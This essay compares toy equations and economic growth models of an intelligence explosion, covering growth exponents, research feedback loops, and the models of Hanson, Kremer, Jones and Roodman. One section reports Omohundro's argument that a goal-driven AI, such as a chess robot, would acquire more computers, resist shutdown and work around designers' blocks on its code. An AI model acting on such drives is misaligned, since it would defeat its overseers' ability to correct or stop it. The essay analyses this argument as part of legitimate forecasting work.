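| Solomonoff, close to the infinity | size of the research community | 2 |
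| Solomonoff, close to the infinity | computing power per dollar | 1.5 |
| Halving series, continuous form | speed of the machine researchers | 2 |
| Moravec, computers only | computer speed | 2 |
| Kurzweil, constant spending | knowledge | 1 |
| Yudkowsky, folded exponential | chip speed | 2 |
| Hines, self-improvement | capability | 1 |
| Hines, diminishing returns | capability | −1 |
| Chalmers, fixed gain and fixed design time | intelligence | 1 |
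| Bostrom, constant recalcitrance | intelligence | 1 |
| Bostrom, falling recalcitrance | intelligence | 2 |

### Where the 2 comes from

In most of these formulas, an exponent of 2 comes from two assumptions, each contributing one factor of x. The first is that a constant research effort, E, raises x by the same percentage every year, so dx/dt = k·E·x. This treats Moore's law as the product of steady effort. The second is that machines take over the research and their effort is proportional to their ability, x. Replacing E with x gives dx/dt = k·x².

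Hines's self-improvement model keeps the second assumption but drops the first. His engineer, working alone, adds the same amount every year instead of the same percentage, so dx/dt = k·E. Replacing E with x gives dx/dt = k·x, which is exponential growth. Hines and Moravec made the same assumption about machines, and Moravec's model produces an explosion instead only because he assumed something different about what people achieve without them.

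The first assumption is the weak point, because the effort spent on chips was growing. Suppose effort grew in proportion to x^h while x grew exponentially. Then the underlying law must be dx/dt = k·E·x^(1−h), and if machines supply their own effort, p = 2 − h. This rule gives the exponent of 1.7 for a workforce growing by 10 percent a year and the exponent of 1.8 for the effort figures Thorstad cites. If effort had grown as fast as chip speed, p would be 1.

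Several authors arrived at an exponent of 2, but this is weak evidence that 2 is right, because they read the same hardware trend in the same way. The exponent also depends on what x measures. In Solomonoff's model, the budget is fixed, so the research community grows only as the square root of computing power per dollar, and computing power has an exponent of 1 + 1/2. In the halving series, which has no budget, computing power has an exponent of 2.

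Sandberg concluded from a much wider set of models, covering cities, populations and whole economies, that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Two economists, Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, had used the infinity to choose an exponent. They required that knowledge not become infinite at any finite date, and that it shrink towards zero in the distant past without reaching zero at any particular date. An exponent above 1 breaks the first condition and an exponent below 1 breaks the second, so the exponent must be exactly 1. Sandberg objected that a simple model need not hold for all time.

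Sandberg was right about that, but "small increasing returns" can take a very long time to matter. With k = 0.347 a year and p = 1.01, the equation reaches infinity after 288 years, and a thousandfold gain arrives only eight months sooner than it would with exponential growth.

The computer scientist Ed Felten dismissed exponents above 1, writing in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered in a comment that human population once grew by 0.001 percent a year, then 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. He agreed that such growth must stop somewhere, but thought it was an open question whether economic growth could still reach 10 percent a year, or 100. This is a better question than whether the exponent can exceed 1, because population growth had already done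 so in the past.

### Which variables appear

The next table covers the equations themselves. Several of the authors discussed further factors in words.

| Formula | Research labour | Computing power | Money | Diminishing returns | Experiments | Delay | Ceiling | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | people and machines | yes | fixed budget | no | no | no | no | no |
| Halving series | machines | yes | no | no | no | shrinks to zero | no | no |
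| Moravec | people and machines | yes | no | some versions | no | no | no | no |
| Kurzweil | no | yes | grows on a schedule | no | no | no | no | no |
| Hines | engineer and system | no | no | one version | no | one version | one version | no |
| Yudkowsky, folding | machines | as speed | no | depends on the curve | no | no | no | no |
| Chalmers | machines | as speed | no | excluded by the thesis | no | design time | no | no |
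| Bostrom | system, project and world | no | no | recalcitrance | no | no | no | no |

Hines's delay and ceiling both come from his fixed-part model, which has a simple growth law once m, the speed of the modifiable part, is eliminated:

dc/dt = k·c·(1 − c/n)²

Capability, c, grows exponentially while it is small, and growth stops as c approaches n, the speed of the part that cannot change. This is the only equation in the table with a built-in limit.

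### What the system wants

All of these formulas assume that a system able to improve itself does so. To make this a choice, let s be the share of its ability that the system spends on improvement. If p = 2, the equation becomes

dx/dt = k·(s·x)·x = s·k·x²

and infinity arrives after 1/(s·k) years. With the usual k, a system that reinvests everything gets there in 2.9 years, and one that reinvests a tenth takes 29. A constant share, however small, only postpones the explosion.

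An explosion can be prevented if the share of effort the system spends on improving itself falls as it becomes more capable. Suppose the system always devotes the same amount of effort to improving itself, as a company might keep a research department of fixed size. Then s = 1/x and growth is only exponential. If the system improves itself only until it is good enough for its job, growth stops. Two systems with the same abilities can therefore grow very differently.

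There is a well-known argument that s will be high. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. A better algorithm improves the system's performance for the rest of its existence, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to look for one. Omohundro's example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would still have reasons to improve its code, acquire more computers and resist being switched off. If its designers blocked access to its code, the robot would treat the barrier as another problem to solve.

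*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) describes these as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and does not claim that every possible system has them. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists some exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources or be as unintelligent as possible.

A more ordinary exception is a deadline. Suppose a system has ten years to do as much of a job as it can, and its speed grows exponentially at a rate of 0.347 a year while it works on itself instead of the job. It does best by improving itself for 7.1 years and working on the job for the remaining 2.9, which completes 34 years' worth of work at its original speed, compared with 10 if it had started at once. If the deadline is less than 2.9 years away, it should not improve itself at all. Whether self-improvement helps a system achieve its goal therefore depends on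 the time available as well as the returns.

Omohundro also argued that a system would have reason to study itself closely before changing anything, because a change that subtly altered its goals would be a disaster by its present standards. If checking each new version takes a long time, the same motive that leads a system to improve itself also slows it down. His argument therefore makes it likely that s is above zero but gives no estimate of its size.

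In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) accepted Omohundro's argument and proposed that researchers leave preferences out of their first models and ask how fast a system could improve if it tried as hard as possible. If even that rate is slow, nobody needs to design an AI that chooses to hold back until its programmers have checked its work. Separating the questions would also stop people from dodging both by saying that an explosion doesn't matter because regulators will prevent it, and that regulators don't matter because an explosion is impossible.

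This is a good reason to calculate the maximum first. But the result is an upper limit, and turning it into a forecast requires an estimate of s. Yudkowsky acknowledged that predicting real outcomes might mean putting the omitted factors back.

Economists have long studied a similar choice, between consuming income now and saving it to produce more later. In their models, the share saved depends on the return to saving and on how impatient people are. In 1998, Hanson applied this approach to explosive growth. In Sandberg's summary, Hanson's model has a slow mode, in which impatience limits investment, and a fast mode, in which returns are so high that people save nearly everything and only their total wealth limits investment. Rising savings might cause a switch to the fast mode around 2150, but only if the savings rate and the returns had just the right values.

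None of the toy equations lets the reinvestment rate s respond to returns in this way. If a system reinvests more when returns are higher, an explosion reinforces itself more strongly than it would with a constant s, and a slowdown is also steeper. As long as people own the machines, the relevant impatience is that of the owners.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter gave another reason to expect heavy reinvestment. He argued that when many programs compete for limited computing power, those that seek more of it will spread and the rest will disappear. Resource-seeking programs would therefore come to dominate the population, even if they were a minority at first. Suppose 1 percent of systems reinvest everything and grow at 0.347 a year, while the others reinvest a tenth and grow at a tenth of that rate. The small group overtakes the large one in less than 15 years. The argument requires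 open competition, and Hutter noted that a tightly governed society, or a single system with no rivals, would be different. He also thought that a lack of will to continue was the most likely obstacle to a singularity, though not a very likely one.

### Who pays for the hardware

Only Solomonoff and Kurzweil include money in their equations, and in both it comes from outside the feedback loop. In the halving series, new chips replace the old ones at no cost. In one of Moravec's versions, the number of computers rises with knowledge, as if greater ability automatically brought in the money to buy them.

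In Solomonoff's model, yearly spending could start at his R = 0.1 but then rise in proportion to the research community, because the community's work earns the money. The model would then reach infinity after 7.5 years, instead of 11 on a fixed budget. Close to that point, the community would grow twice as fast at any given size as it does on a fixed budget, and the exponent in the growth equation for computing power per dollar would rise from 1.5 to 2.

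If the supply of hardware is fixed, an intelligence explosion would have to come from better software. Hutter thought such an explosion implausible, but he gave hardly any argument for this. Yudkowsky's example of a clumsy AI that learns to do the same work with 1 percent of its hardware shows that better software could at least produce a large jump.

Machines also wear out and use electricity. One contributor to Hanson's 1998 discussion, in the *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, wrote that "a simple resistive term" could make any singularity non-singular, and that such terms always exist. The simplest one is a steady loss at a rate u:

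dx/dt = k·x² − u·x

With k = 0.347 and x starting at 1, x becomes infinite after 2.9 years if there are no losses, after 3.4 years if the loss rate u is 0.1 a year, and after 6.7 years if it is 0.3. Growth fails to start only if u is at least as large as k. To stop an explosion that is already under way, the resistance must grow with x at least as strongly as the growth term does. So the contributor was right that some term will stop the explosion, but a term for ordinary maintenance will not.

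A model of cities in Sandberg's review has the same form. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues found that larger cities produce more wealth and invention per person, which gives the growth term an exponent above 1. Upkeep uses resources in proportion to the city's size. Growth heads toward infinity until resources run short, and then the city starts to collapse unless an innovation resets the limits. Each cycle is shorter than the last, so innovations have to come ever faster, and the toy equations assume that they always arrive in time.

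Resources also affect what an explosion means for everyone else. Hutter distinguished an "inward" explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, from an "outward" one, in which more and more matter becomes computers of the same quality. The first ends at the best computer that physics allows, while the second ends when the accessible matter runs out, after people and machines have been competing for it. The equations represent both as a rising x. Sandberg pointed out that even an outward explosion spreading through space must eventually slow down, because the volume within reach can grow only as the cube of time. Knowledge is less constrained because the physical limits on storing information are so high.

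### Chess ratings and other scales

Every formula treats ability as a number, but most of the writers did not say how to measure it. Felten used chess to show why this matters. Chess players have Elo ratings, which are defined so that a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64 percent of the points in their games. The ratings of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, by about 50 points a year, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially.

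Felten then asked, on the Princeton CITP blog, what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. Design ability would rise only with the logarithm of intelligence (I), so dI/dt would be proportional to log I. Intelligence at time T would then grow roughly as T·log T, barely faster than a straight line. Kurzweil's chess argument can lead to the same equation. Felten considered logarithmic returns very plausible for machine design but admitted that nobody could be sure.

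Readers objected that a straight line in Elo is exponential improvement, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Felten set out their argument in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). An Elo difference corresponds to a ratio of expected scores, and every 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. Raising ten to the power of a player's rating divided by 400 gives a second scale with the same predictions about games. Felten called such a scale "ExpElo". A gain of 50 Elo points a year is growth of 33 percent a year on this scale.

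Felten defended Elo as the natural choice because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's player classes each span 200 points. A reader, Sami Liedes, replied that games only rank players, so any numerical measure of their skill is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably true of chess.

The choice of scale greatly affects the results of a growth equation. If computing power grows by 60 percent a year, as Felten assumed, ExpElo has risen roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the exponent 0.6. The table shows the results if design ability follows each scale and design work adds either a fixed amount or a fixed percentage to intelligence.

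| Design ability | Work adds fixed amounts | Work adds percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Like Elo, log I | about T·log T | double exponential |
| Like ExpElo, I^0.6 | about T^2.5 | infinite in finite time |

The same chess record is compatible with all four outcomes. Chess officials' conventions give no basis for choosing between them, because the officials designed their scale to sort human players into classes. That choice requires knowing how much faster research goes when the machine doing it improves.

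The link between computing power and skill can also change. According to the LessWrong post *The Curve of Capability*, some of the strongest Go programs of the 1990s and early 2000s gained nothing from faster processors because they relied on hand-written knowledge. With a new method, Monte Carlo tree search, Go programs then began to improve with computing power along the same curve as chess programs. A system that rewrites its own methods may therefore not stay on one curve.

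Yudkowsky gave an example in which the units are easy to miss. A sceptic might argue that w units of thinking yield log(w) units of improvement, and that reinvesting that improvement yields log(w + log(w)), which is hardly more. If w is 1,000, reinvestment raises the total amount of thinking by only 0.7 percent. But this assumes that a unit of improvement adds one unit of thinking. If it adds 1,000, the same process levels off at about ten times the original amount of thinking.

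A logarithmic scale changes how the approach to a true infinity looks, but it can't remove the infinity, because the logarithm of an infinite quantity is also infinite. Suppose a chess program's computing power follows the p = 2 curve, and each doubling adds about 73 Elo points, the rate that Thompson, Ge and Manso found. The program gains 73 points in the first 1.4 years and a total of about 730 by the day before the infinity, so nobody watching its rating would expect anything special to happen the next day.

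Conversely, steady progress can look like an explosion. Sandberg turned an informal sketch by Yudkowsky into a model in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate, but people notice little difference between machines far below their own level. Progress seems negligible for decades, and then machines appear to shoot past the human range.

### Bounded scales

Some abilities have a maximum. Felten asked his readers to imagine a chess player who makes a mistake in 1 percent of positions and plays games of fifty moves. This player gets through about half the games without an error, and so scores at least 25 percent against a perfect opponent, which puts the player within 200 Elo points of perfection. Chess ability therefore has a maximum on either scale, and research by the computer scientist Ken Regan put the top Elo rating at around 3600.

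A reader asked why it wouldn't count as an explosion if machines stopped "growing up" and started "growing out", since anyone can copy a near-perfect chess player without limit. Felten answered that more chess machines would make little difference to human life. That is true of chess, but copies of a good chip designer would be useful. Solomonoff expected machines far more intelligent than people, but his equation measures only the effective size of the research community, which copies of a human-level machine would also increase.

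Hutter considered a limit on intelligence in general. He and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They scored it from 0 to 1 by averaging performance over all environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Intelligence on this scale therefore cannot become infinite. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run.

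But a different scale can make the result infinite again. Suppose a chess program's score, I, rises steadily and reaches perfection, 1, at a certain date. Measured as 1/(1 − I), the score becomes infinite on that date, even though the program has only stopped making mistakes. Hutter preferred the original scale because a program that scores 0.001 more than another is only slightly more intelligent.

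For long projects, the second scale may be more useful. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* turned from ratings to error rates, which many AI tests use. A machine that gets 99 percent of steps right makes one mistake in every 100 steps on average, and at 99.9 percent it makes one in every 1,000. That improvement is less than a percentage point, but it lets the machine attempt projects ten times as long with the same chance of finishing without a mistake. It also raises 1/(1 − I) tenfold.

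### Speed and intelligence

The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected in 2016 that speed alone is not intelligence. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports his argument that a dog would never beat a decent human at chess, no matter how fast it thought.

Hutter had examined the difference more closely in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. He imagined a society of minds running as software and asked how extra computing power would affect them. If it speeds up the minds and their simulated surroundings equally, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If it speeds up only the minds, they can think longer about each decision, but new information seems to them to arrive more slowly. If it is used to run more minds at the same speed, no individual gets cleverer, though the society may invent more each year. Hutter expected hyperbolic growth in computing power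 to bring an explosion in speed, but not necessarily one in intelligence.

The halving series describes only speed, and Solomonoff's equation describes only the effective size of a community. Both leave out cleverness and the information gained from experiments. Leaving out experiments, as every formula does, is the more serious omission, because a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for their results. Extra cleverness might reduce the number of experiments needed, but no equation in the table has a variable for that.

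Walsh's dog is a weaker objection to these two models because both start with machines that can already do a human researcher's job, and Kitchen had thought speed alone would be enough in that case. The dog does show that both models assume k is above zero. Dogs do not design computers, so k is zero for a dog, and the models then give the same flat line whatever the exponent.

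## Economic growth models and the same feedback loop

Economists have studied a loop much like the one in the toy equations, with people in place of machines. More people have more ideas, better ideas help them produce more food, and more food supports more people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modeled this loop and tested the model on a million years of population estimates. Von Foerster had already fitted a hyperbolic curve to the human population, and Kremer showed how two ordinary economic assumptions could produce such a curve.

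### More people, more ideas

Let N be population and A the level of technology. Output is A·N^a, where a is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the one before. Following Malthus, Kremer assumed that population rises or falls until income per head, A·N^(a−1), returns to the level where births and deaths balance. N is then proportional to A^(1/(1−a)). If a is two thirds, doubling A supports eight times as many people.

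The other assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention without using it up. Technology then grows at a percentage rate proportional to population:

(dA/dt)/A = g·N

where g is research productivity per person. In percentage terms, population grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology, so

dN/dt = (g/(1−a))·N²

which has a growth exponent of 2.

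Kremer checked this against 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Population growth was about 0.52 percentage points a year higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed very close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. At that slope, a population starting at 3 billion in 1960 would become infinite in 2023, three years before von Foerster's date.

The early population figures are rough, but Kremer argues that random errors in them bias the test against the model. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly, when the model predicts that they grow slowly. A harder problem is that something else might have sped up growth over the same period.

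Kremer therefore looked for regions that had lost contact. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If all five began with the same technology and the same number of people per square kilometre, the largest region had the most inventors and should have advanced fastest. The table compares population densities in about 1500 with the model's predictions when its one free constant is set to match the Old World.

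| Region | Area, million km² | People per km², c. 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | 0.031 |

Kremer ranks the regions' technology in the same order as their land area, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. The model fits the numbers less well than the order. It predicts far too few people in the Americas, and fitting it requires a constant about six times the one Kremer estimated from world population. Five regions are also too few to separate the effect of population from other advantages of a large continent, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

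A small community can lose techniques faster than it invents them, but A never falls in Kremer's main model or in the toy equations. Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools, and the population of Flinders Island died out about four thousand years after the sea cut the island off.

A fuller version of the model also explains why the acceleration stopped. People can raise only so many children in a generation, so once technology improves fast enough, output grows faster than population and income per head rises. Richer people then choose smaller families. New ideas still raise output, but higher output no longer leads to more researchers. Machines that do research could restore that link, because people can buy more of them as output grows.

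### Jones's equation

Charles Jones, another growth economist, thought Kremer's research equation was too generous. It implies that productivity should grow faster whenever the population is larger, but in the decades after the Second World War productivity growth in rich countries was flat or falling. In 1995 he published a more flexible version:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. As in the modified version of Solomonoff's model, λ accounts for stepping on toes and β for fishing out. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ = 1, but increases it by only 41 percent if λ = 0.5.

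If β is 0, a fixed team improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds the same amount every year, so the percentage gain keeps shrinking. Kremer's simple equation is the case where λ = 1 and β = 0.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ·L^λ·A^(−β), which stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at λ·n/β. A constant number of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth.

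Kremer used an earlier draft of Jones's work to estimate both exponents. Productivity growth of 2 percent a year with population growth of 1 percent means λ is twice β. Kremer combined this ratio with the long-run population record to get λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. A λ above 1 means researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way, which Solomonoff suspected was true of machines. These estimates are rough because they depend on two round growth rates and assume the exponents were the same in the Stone Age and the twentieth century.

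### Replacing the researchers with software

Ord explains how recent models apply Jones's equation to AI. A becomes the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing, and C is the computing power available for research. If the software can do a researcher's job, total research labour is L = C·A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

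With C fixed, this is the general growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth reaches infinity in finite time if λ is larger than β. The toy equations with an exponent of 2 are the case λ = 1 and β = 0, in which researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find.

The table gives the time for a thousandfold improvement, with the usual k of 0.347 a year. In the "people" column, the number of researchers stays constant and the exponent is 1 − β.

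| λ | β | p with machines | Years, people | Years, machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 177 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 53 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 177 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2,900 | 177 |

Handing the research to machines adds λ to the exponent, whatever β is. In the bottom row, this makes progress sixteen times as fast without causing an explosion. In the second row, a field in which people would need 177 years explodes within about six years when machines do the research. Slow progress by a constant number of people is therefore weak evidence against an explosion, unless ideas are getting harder to find fast enough to outweigh λ.

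Ord points out that this is really a labour explosion, because A measures how many researchers' worth of work the machines do, not how intelligent they are. He considers the model roughly a lower bound, since machines could also work on becoming more intelligent. But like Yudkowsky's "least-case argument", it leaves out things that would slow progress, such as the time needed for construction and experiments.

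### Eighteen times as many researchers

The clearest record of fishing out is for computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports the eighteenfold rise that Thorstad cites in the research needed to double chip density. It also finds research effort rising and progress per researcher falling in every industry, product and group of firms it examines.

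This rules out β = 0 for chips, but β is still small. Since density rose about three-million-fold at a steady pace, 18^λ must equal 3,000,000^β in Jones's equation, which makes β about 0.19 times λ. If machines had been doing the research, p would have been 1 + 0.81·λ. That gives the earlier figure of 1.8 if λ is 1, but only 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The record determines only the ratio of the two exponents, but for chips that ratio favours an explosion for any positive λ.

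Other fields could easily give the opposite result. If a country's productivity rises by 1 percent a year while its research workforce grows by 4 percent, β is four times λ, and at λ = 1 the exponent with machines is −2. Progress in chips also required far more researchers, but output per researcher fell much less than chip density rose.

The loop therefore depends on progress that adds to research labour. A better chip or a more efficient program makes machine researchers cheaper, while a better drug does so very indirectly. Estimates for AI software come closest to measuring the relevant kind of progress, and they are much more recent.

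Sandberg describes a growth model in which research also uses equipment, and richer economies can buy more of it. Progress is proportional to equipment raised to a power e, as well as to the terms in Jones's equation. If an economy invests a fixed share of its output, equipment eventually grows in proportion to technology, and the growth exponent for a constant number of people becomes 1 + e − β. This exceeds 1 when e is larger than β, so an economy could in principle explode without machine researchers. The widespread decline in progress per researcher suggests that β is usually too large for that.

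### Hanson's economy of machine workers

In September 1998, three days after suggesting that the case for a singularity be put into ordinary growth models, Hanson told the list that he had tried to do so in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998). He said that growth could easily rise tenfold or more, and that wages could fall as fast as computer prices.

The full model is in Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output depends on four things:

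Y = A·L^a·K^b·M^c

Here A is general technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. Labour is the sum of human workers, H, and machines that can do the same jobs, U. At first these machines cost more than their work is worth, so nobody buys them. As computer prices fall, employers eventually buy machine workers until one more of them is worth no more than one more ordinary computer.

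Technology, population and computer prices all change at rates set from outside the model. Hanson chose a = 0.25, b = 0.5 and c = 0.02, with general technology growing by 1 percent a year, population by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halving every two years, a continuous fall of f = 34.7 percent a year. Without machine workers, output grows at

(1% + 1.5%·a + f·c) / (1 − b − c)

Once machines do the jobs, their labour gets cheaper along with computers, and the rate becomes

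(1% + f·(a + c)) / (1 − b − a − c)

The numerator of each fraction adds up the improvements that come from outside. Dividing by the denominator accounts for reinvestment, since extra output buys extra capital, which produces more output.

| | People only | Machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside improvements, per year | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| Multiplier from reinvestment | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Growth of output, per year | 4.3% | 45% |
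| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

About half the multiplier with machine workers comes from an economy's ability to buy them with its output, which it can't do with people. The fivefold rise in the top line comes from applying the speed of progress in computers to a quarter of the economy. Neither effect requires discoveries to come faster than before. If prices fall at the pace Epoch AI estimates for AI chips since 2023, the same formula gives growth of 51 percent a year.

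In this economy, wages halve every two years, because a machine can do the same job and machines keep getting cheaper. Hanson wrote that wages might fall below what a person needs to live on. People could still become much richer if they kept a constant share of the capital, including the machines, but someone with only labour to sell would not.

### Why he held back

In Hanson's model, unlike the halving series, computer prices fall at the same speed however many machines are working, so there is no intelligence explosion. Hanson left the feedback out on purpose. Doug Bailey, a subscriber who had asked about this, quoted Hanson's explanation that economists agreed less about models in which growth changes technology, and that he wanted "to avoid the accusation that I cooked my big growth speedup implications".

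Bailey thought this was a good reason but suspected that machine managers would also put capital to better use. Hanson answered that cheaper computing already accounted for that effect, unless there was a reason to expect a new relationship between inputs and output.

The paper does include one version with feedback, in which people learn by doing. General technology improves with the total amount the economy has ever produced, and computers get cheaper with the total number ever made. Hanson chose the strength of both effects to reproduce the 4.3 percent growth of the original example, then moved a little of labour's contribution from people to machines.

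| Exponent on human labour | Doubling time, no feedback | Doubling time, learning by doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 years | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 14 years | 13 months |
| 0.24 | about 14 years | no steady rate, growth keeps accelerating |

Changing a single exponent by one hundredth is enough to turn ordinary growth into an explosion. This shows how much Hanson's caution mattered, but it is also a reason to distrust the version with feedback. Nobody can measure labour's exponent to within a hundredth, and an economy this close to the threshold would have crossed it long ago if small amounts of automation had the effect the model predicts.

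The cautious version is optimistic in other ways. It assumes that machines never wear out and can start work as soon as they are bought. It also assumes that computer prices keep halving while the economy grows far faster than any economy ever has, even though such growth would put enormous pressure on chip factories and power supplies.

### Jobs that only people can do

Hanson allowed that some customers might insist on a human, perhaps for status, and that some jobs might be hard to automate. He therefore permanently reserved a fifth of labour's contribution for people. Output then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, which hardly changes the conclusion.

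That result depends on the form of his equation. Its elasticity of substitution is 1, so enough of everything else can always make up for scarce human work. With an elasticity of 0.5, as in Hines's fixed-part model, scarce human work limits output. For example, if people start out spread evenly over all the tasks in the economy, and machines then take over 95 percent of the tasks and do them in unlimited quantities, output can rise only twentyfold. If all the displaced workers move into the remaining 5 percent, the ceiling rises to 400 times the original output.

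More generally, if people still do a share s of the tasks, the ceiling is proportional to 1/s², so it becomes infinite only when machines do every task. If machines take over a twentieth of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling rises by about 11 percent a year. That growth is fast by historical standards but only exponential, even though the machines have unlimited ability at the tasks they can do.

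The same bottleneck can occur inside research. If every project has a step that needs a person or a slow experiment, and nothing can substitute for that step, effective research labour stops rising with software efficiency. L is then constant in Jones's equation, and the growth exponent falls from 1 + λ − β back to 1 − β. So λ > β is enough for an explosion only if machines can do all of the work, or if other work can easily substitute for the part they can't do.

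Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, survey models of this kind and track growth in output, growth in wages, and workers' share of output. Nordhaus, who measured the long fall in computing costs, proposed using such quantities to test whether an economic singularity was approaching, and concluded that one was not near. He saw the central question as how easily information and computing can replace other inputs. If they can do so easily enough, productivity growth should speed up and capital should take a rising share of income.

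These tests detect gradual change better than sudden change. In Hanson's simplest model, output grows at 4.3 percent until machines become cheap enough to do people's jobs, so the statistics for the year before would look normal. In another version of his model, computers take over one type of job after another, which would give economists some warning. Capital's share can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker trade unions.

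### Three growth modes

Hanson's other approach was to study past growth. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians that the economy might switch within about fifty years to a new pace, with output doubling in between one month and four years. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), a later revision of the underlying analysis, fits world output since two million BC with three exponentials.

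| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The average error was 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. If the next change were like earlier ones, output would double every one to three weeks afterward. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

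The precision is misleading because he had only three earlier speed-ups to compare, and one of them was a switch from the growth of animal brains, which isn't economic growth. A different fit to the same data, using four exponentials, gave a next doubling time of anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. The preferred version also implied that the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both before he revised the paper.

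Over long periods, Hanson's growth modes closely approximate a smooth hyperbola. Output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode, and its growth rate then doubled 7.9 times. For farming, the figures were 7.6 and 7.2. A growth rate proportional to x^(p−1) would produce those ratios with p of about 1.9. Unlike a hyperbola, however, Hanson's economy grows steadily between jumps, with little sign of the next one.

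### Acceleration against two steady centuries

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to the smooth curve with better statistics. He modelled world output since 10,000 BC as hyperbolic growth with random shocks, so a plague or a lucky invention can shift the whole path. His preferred growth exponent is 1.55 (standard error 0.05), which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half.

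In Roodman's model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, since that conflicts with physics. He suggests that it might still rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that growth might destroy something it depends on and collapse. The tiny probability depends on the assumption that one law governs all of history, which is in doubt.

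World output has recently grown more slowly than the curve predicts. If we leave out shocks and depreciation, a curve with an exponent of 1.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of 6.5 percent a year in 2019. By Roodman's figures, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7 percent a year. That doubling time of 19 years is three times the 6.3 years of Hanson's industrial mode. In 2000, Hanson explained the gap as a slow transition that was only half complete, but two decades later growth had not moved towards the faster pace.

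The United States has been near the technological frontier for most of the last two centuries. Its output per head has grown on average 1.7 percent a year since 1820, and that rate has changed remarkably little. Roodman argues that this steadiness is harder to explain than acceleration. If capital and labour together have constant returns, adding better technology gives increasing returns, and growth can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. Economists usually get steady growth from such models by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate.

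In Jones's equation, that input is population, but American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s without a matching slowdown in economic growth per head. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) attributes much of the growth of the last fifty years to changes that can't continue forever. Americans got more education, talented people moved into jobs that suited them better, and a rising share of the workforce went into research. Once those gains run out, growth could slow markedly. Jones suggests that new researchers could come from among people whom poverty or discrimination has kept out of science and, in the longer run, from AI.

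## Compute-centric models of AI research

Jones suggested AI as a source of new researchers, but a growth model also has to specify how many there would be and what they would run on. Growth models of AI research measure both in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. A company that halves the computing its programs need doubles its effective compute with the same chips. If those programs do research, the company can run twice as many AI researchers.

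### Tasks automated in stages

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published an influential early model of this kind in 2023. Most of the toy equations use one number for everything a machine can do. Davidson instead split mental work, including research, into many tasks. AI can do each task once developers have trained it with enough effective compute, starting with the easy ones. Research therefore speeds up long before AI can do all of it, but the tasks left to people limit the overall speedup, as the fixed part does in Hines's model.

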